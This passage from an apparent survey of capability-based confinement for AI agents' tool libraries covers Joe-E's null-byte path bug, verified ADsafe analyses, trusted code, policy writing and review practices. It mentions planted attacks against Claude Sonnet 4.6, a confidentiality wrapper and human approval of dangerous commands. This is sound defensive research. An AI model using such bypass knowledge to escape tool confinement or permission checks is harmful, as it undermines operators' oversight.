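Joe-E's developers later found a mistake in their own file library. According to Joe-E's project page, the code that checked file names didn't correctly handle names containing a *null byte*, a character with the value zero. Java treats a null byte as an ordinary character, but the C functions it uses to open files treat it as the end of the name.

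The library rejected the name `..`, which refers to the parent folder. A program could get around the check with a name such as `"..\0x"`. The Java code treated this as a four-character name different from `..`, but the C code stopped reading at the null byte and opened the parent folder. The developers fixed the check in version 2.2.3.

This is the same failure as a weak `pathOK`. The checking code and the code that opened the file interpreted the same text differently, even though experts on this problem wrote the library. Joe-E had more than 300 automated tests, including several for each restriction on the language, but such tests can miss a mistake that comes from an assumption about C, much as Tan and Croft found in the Java Development Kit's own interface code.

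Joe-E's developers also had to release a new version of the list for Java 6, and to update the verifier because using the new list with the new Java version would otherwise have been unsound. The project page doesn't explain the problem further. These updates show that a list of safe functions is valid only for the versions that someone checked.

### Two analyses of ADsafe

ADsafe was Yahoo!'s system for running advertisements safely on other people's web pages. Scripts on a page normally share one global environment, which gives them access to the network, stored data and the page itself. ADsafe restricted advertisements to a subset of JavaScript and gave them a library with more limited access. Mettler and colleagues note that a checker could approve an advertisement without rewriting its code.

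Two teams analyzed ADsafe with automated tools. *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* describes one analysis, which used a type checker for JavaScript. The researchers expressed the sandbox's intended properties as types, so code that broke one would fail the type check. They verified several important properties, showed that another did not hold, and found and fixed several vulnerabilities.

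*Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* precisely defines how a restricted version of JavaScript behaves and presents a tool that determines whether any program in that language could get around a library's protections. The tool found a previously unknown vulnerability in ADsafe, which many people had already examined. After the vulnerability was repaired, the tool verified that ADsafe confined untrusted code.

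When a sound analysis like these approves a library, it rules out every violation of the property it checks. The reviews of the DarpaBrowser and Joe-E couldn't do this, because a person reading code can miss a mistake. The approval still depends on the tool's description of JavaScript and on whether the researchers chose the right property, and it applies only to the version they analyzed.

### Advice on what to trust

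Mettler and colleagues count every component written in ordinary Java as part of the trusted computing base, because it can break the rules that Joe-E code must follow. They applied this to Waterken, a server that hosts web applications from people who don't trust each other. Waterken has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java, so almost a quarter of it is outside the verifier's rules. The null-byte bug is good evidence for this approach, since an error in Joe-E's own library broke its guarantees about files.

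A tool library can also depend on services that no compiler can check. In one of the TACIT paper's examples, an agent uses a second language model to summarize secret contracts. The type checker can verify that the agent's code passes no capabilities to the model, but not that the model's provider discards the contracts afterward. If the provider kept them, they could affect the model's answers to later requests. Odersky and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the harness to ensure that the contracts are discarded, and they don't describe a test for this.

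The paper also recommends limiting external commands and, where security is critical, adding an operating-system sandbox, but it doesn't test this advice. The advice is still sensible, since several people who ran strangers' Haskell code also came to rely on sandboxes.

OpenAI's advice to check arguments and permissions on every call has stronger support. Path traversal and command injection are common among the confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and both occur when a tool accepts an argument it should reject. But nobody seems to have measured how much following this advice reduces such errors.

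### Advice on who may declare code safe

Joe-E lets any application developer add classes to the list of permitted classes. Mettler and colleagues warn that this is risky and requires someone who knows the pitfalls. They suggest that an expert in capabilities design the interfaces between a system's parts, giving each part only the access it needs. Less specialized programmers could then write most of the parts, and their code would only have to pass the verifier.

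The only evidence for this division of labor is the designers' own experience. They found Joe-E's restrictions manageable when they wrote Waterken and converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines. They didn't test whether other programmers could work this way, and they expected that most would need training.

Odersky and colleagues propose a similar division for agents. Specialists would write the capability library once, and each task would get a small file listing the resources the agent may use. An agent could draft the typed functions for a new tool, but a person would review them before any agent used them. They argue that people can read such files more easily than the JSON descriptions now used for agents' tools, but the paper doesn't test this with reviewers.

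In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, few testers refused a clearly dangerous command, which is a reason for caution. People might do better reviewing one short file before a task than answering dozens of prompts during it. But if operators create a new file for every task, they could tire of reading the files just as people tire of answering prompts.

*Safe coding* also divides work between specialists and other programmers. An organization gives its programmers libraries and tools that make certain mistakes impossible or very difficult. Odersky and colleagues call safe coding a less ambitious relative of their own method. They write that organizations with many programmers have used it successfully, but they give no figures.

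### Advice on evidence

Joe-E's designers excluded methods unless they had a reason to permit them. The DarpaBrowser review supports this default, because the reviewers found methods that the E project had permitted by accident. Leaving out a safe method is somewhat inconvenient for programmers, but they will notice and can ask for it. Nobody is likely to complain about an unsafe method that has been permitted.

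Programs can misuse even permitted features, so Mettler and colleagues also recommend writing down how much authority each type may grant. The documentation for `File`, for example, would state that it grants access to one file or to one folder and its contents. A reviewer can then check every method of `File`, and every subclass, against that statement. They used this rule in Waterken and found it helpful, but they didn't compare it with a review without such statements.

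Rust programmers often omit the safety comments that unsafe functions should have. Tool library developers would probably omit statements about authority at least as often, unless an automated check required them. No study has counted how many tool libraries include such statements.

The DarpaBrowser's renderer is a good model for hostile tests because the developers ran it both with and without confinement. Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT's `Classified` wrapper in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted attack even without the wrapper, so its resistance with the wrapper was not strong evidence that the wrapper worked.

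Formal analysis has the best record of these methods. In ADsafe, two tools found real vulnerabilities and verified the repaired code. But none of the published advice described here for agents' tool libraries requires formal analysis. The effort involved is probably one reason, since each ADsafe team first had to build a tool for its version of JavaScript. Most tool libraries are written in full Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyze than a restricted subset.

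### Advice on repeating a review

Joe-E's verifier checks each file separately, so adding a file doesn't invalidate the earlier results for unchanged files, and frequent checking takes little work. This applies only to the verifier's rules, but the list of permitted methods had to change for Java 6, even for programs whose source code stayed the same.

Mozilla's cargo-vet is stricter and requires an audit of each new version of a package. Such a rule might help agents too, since Kraishan found that MCP servers often change after their first release. But cargo-vet can compare two copies of the source code, and an operator who connects to a remote server may have nothing to compare.

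An audit rule based only on changes can miss older mistakes such as the null-byte bug, which had been in the library since before version 2.2.3. To find it, the library's developers needed to learn something new about code they already had. When one library turns out to have such a bug, developers of similar libraries have a reason to check their own, but none of this advice includes that step.

### Undefined behavior and excess authority

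Research on Rust and Java is only partly useful as a guide for tool libraries. Rust has a published list of undefined behaviors, and tools can detect many of them. Reading freed memory is a bug regardless of what the program is for.

Excess authority has no general definition. A backup program needs a function that deletes files, but the same function would be dangerous in a calculator. Java's `getParentFile()` became a problem only when Joe-E's designers decided what authority a `File` should grant. A person has to make that decision for each application before a scanner can look for violations.

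This explains why counts of excess authority are rare. Researchers could run Miri on tests from hundreds of Rust packages because the same rules applied to all of them. To measure excess authority across tool libraries, they would need either a policy for each library or a general policy that a library's author might reject. Kraishan's estimate of how many MCP servers request unnecessarily broad permissions depends on a general policy.

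However, the difference is smaller than it appears. Rust's list of undefined behaviors is incomplete and may change, and two AI models gave different answers about which missing safety conditions were real defects. The ADsafe analyses also show that excess authority can be detected automatically once someone has written a precise policy. The researchers' tools didn't need information about any advertisement's purpose.

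Writing the policy may be harder than enforcing it, and even perfect enforcement doesn't help if the policy grants the wrong access. Java's Security Manager let developers write very detailed policies, but Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015) found in *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* that developers regularly misunderstood or misused it.

### What types can state

Supporters of capabilities reply that types can express part of a policy in a form a compiler can check. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a photo viewer with plugins for different image formats. Each plugin must provide one function, which takes the bytes of an image file and returns the colors of its pixels. The plugin must also be immutable, so it can't retain one image while it decodes another.

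In ordinary Java, a plugin with this interface could open files or contact a server, but in Joe-E it can use only what the viewer passes to it and what the list permits. The description of one function is therefore the whole security policy for access to data and outside resources. A hostile plugin could still return the wrong picture, and it could run forever because Joe-E doesn't limit time or memory.

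Types can also reduce how much code an auditor has to read. After each request, Waterken saves every object that the request changed. If an application secretly kept one of those objects and changed it later, Waterken wouldn't save the change. In an online game, this error might let a player spend money and still have it. Waterken's developers required both the objects that applications use to make requests and the results they get back to be immutable. Joe-E's verifier checks this, so an auditor doesn't have to search every application for the mistake.

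TACIT and ELBA allow more specific policies. In the contracts example, a short definition limits the agent to two resources, a database of contracts and one output file. Zhou and colleagues suggest policies for parts of a task, such as starting one agent for each customer and giving it only that customer's data. They also point out that a capability could represent all the files on one branch of a Git project instead of a physical file or folder, which an operating-system sandbox can't easily express.

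But types usually leave some of the policy to ordinary code. Mettler and colleagues describe a currency for an online game, in which a `Purse` object holds money and only the holder of a `Currency` object can create more. The function that moves money from the purse `src` into another purse includes these steps, slightly simplified:

```
if (amount > src.balance)
  throw new IllegalArgumentException();
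src.balance -= amount;
balance += amount;
```

If someone deleted the first two lines, a player could take 100 coins from an empty purse, leaving it with a balance of −100, then abandon the purse and keep the coins. Every type would stay the same, and the verifier would accept the program. But Joe-E limits how much an auditor has to read to find the mistake, because only code in the two short classes `Currency` and `Purse` can change a balance directly.

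Developers can also build a policy into the design of a tool, without an advanced type system. Zhou and colleagues describe how to do this for their bibliography agent, which may write only records from the DBLP database. The developer replaces the separate tools for fetching a record and writing to a file with one tool that does both, and gives the agent no other way to write. This works in Python as well as in Haskell, and an auditor has only one function to check. But the agent can no longer sort or filter the records in a program before writing them, so the model has to inspect them one by one.
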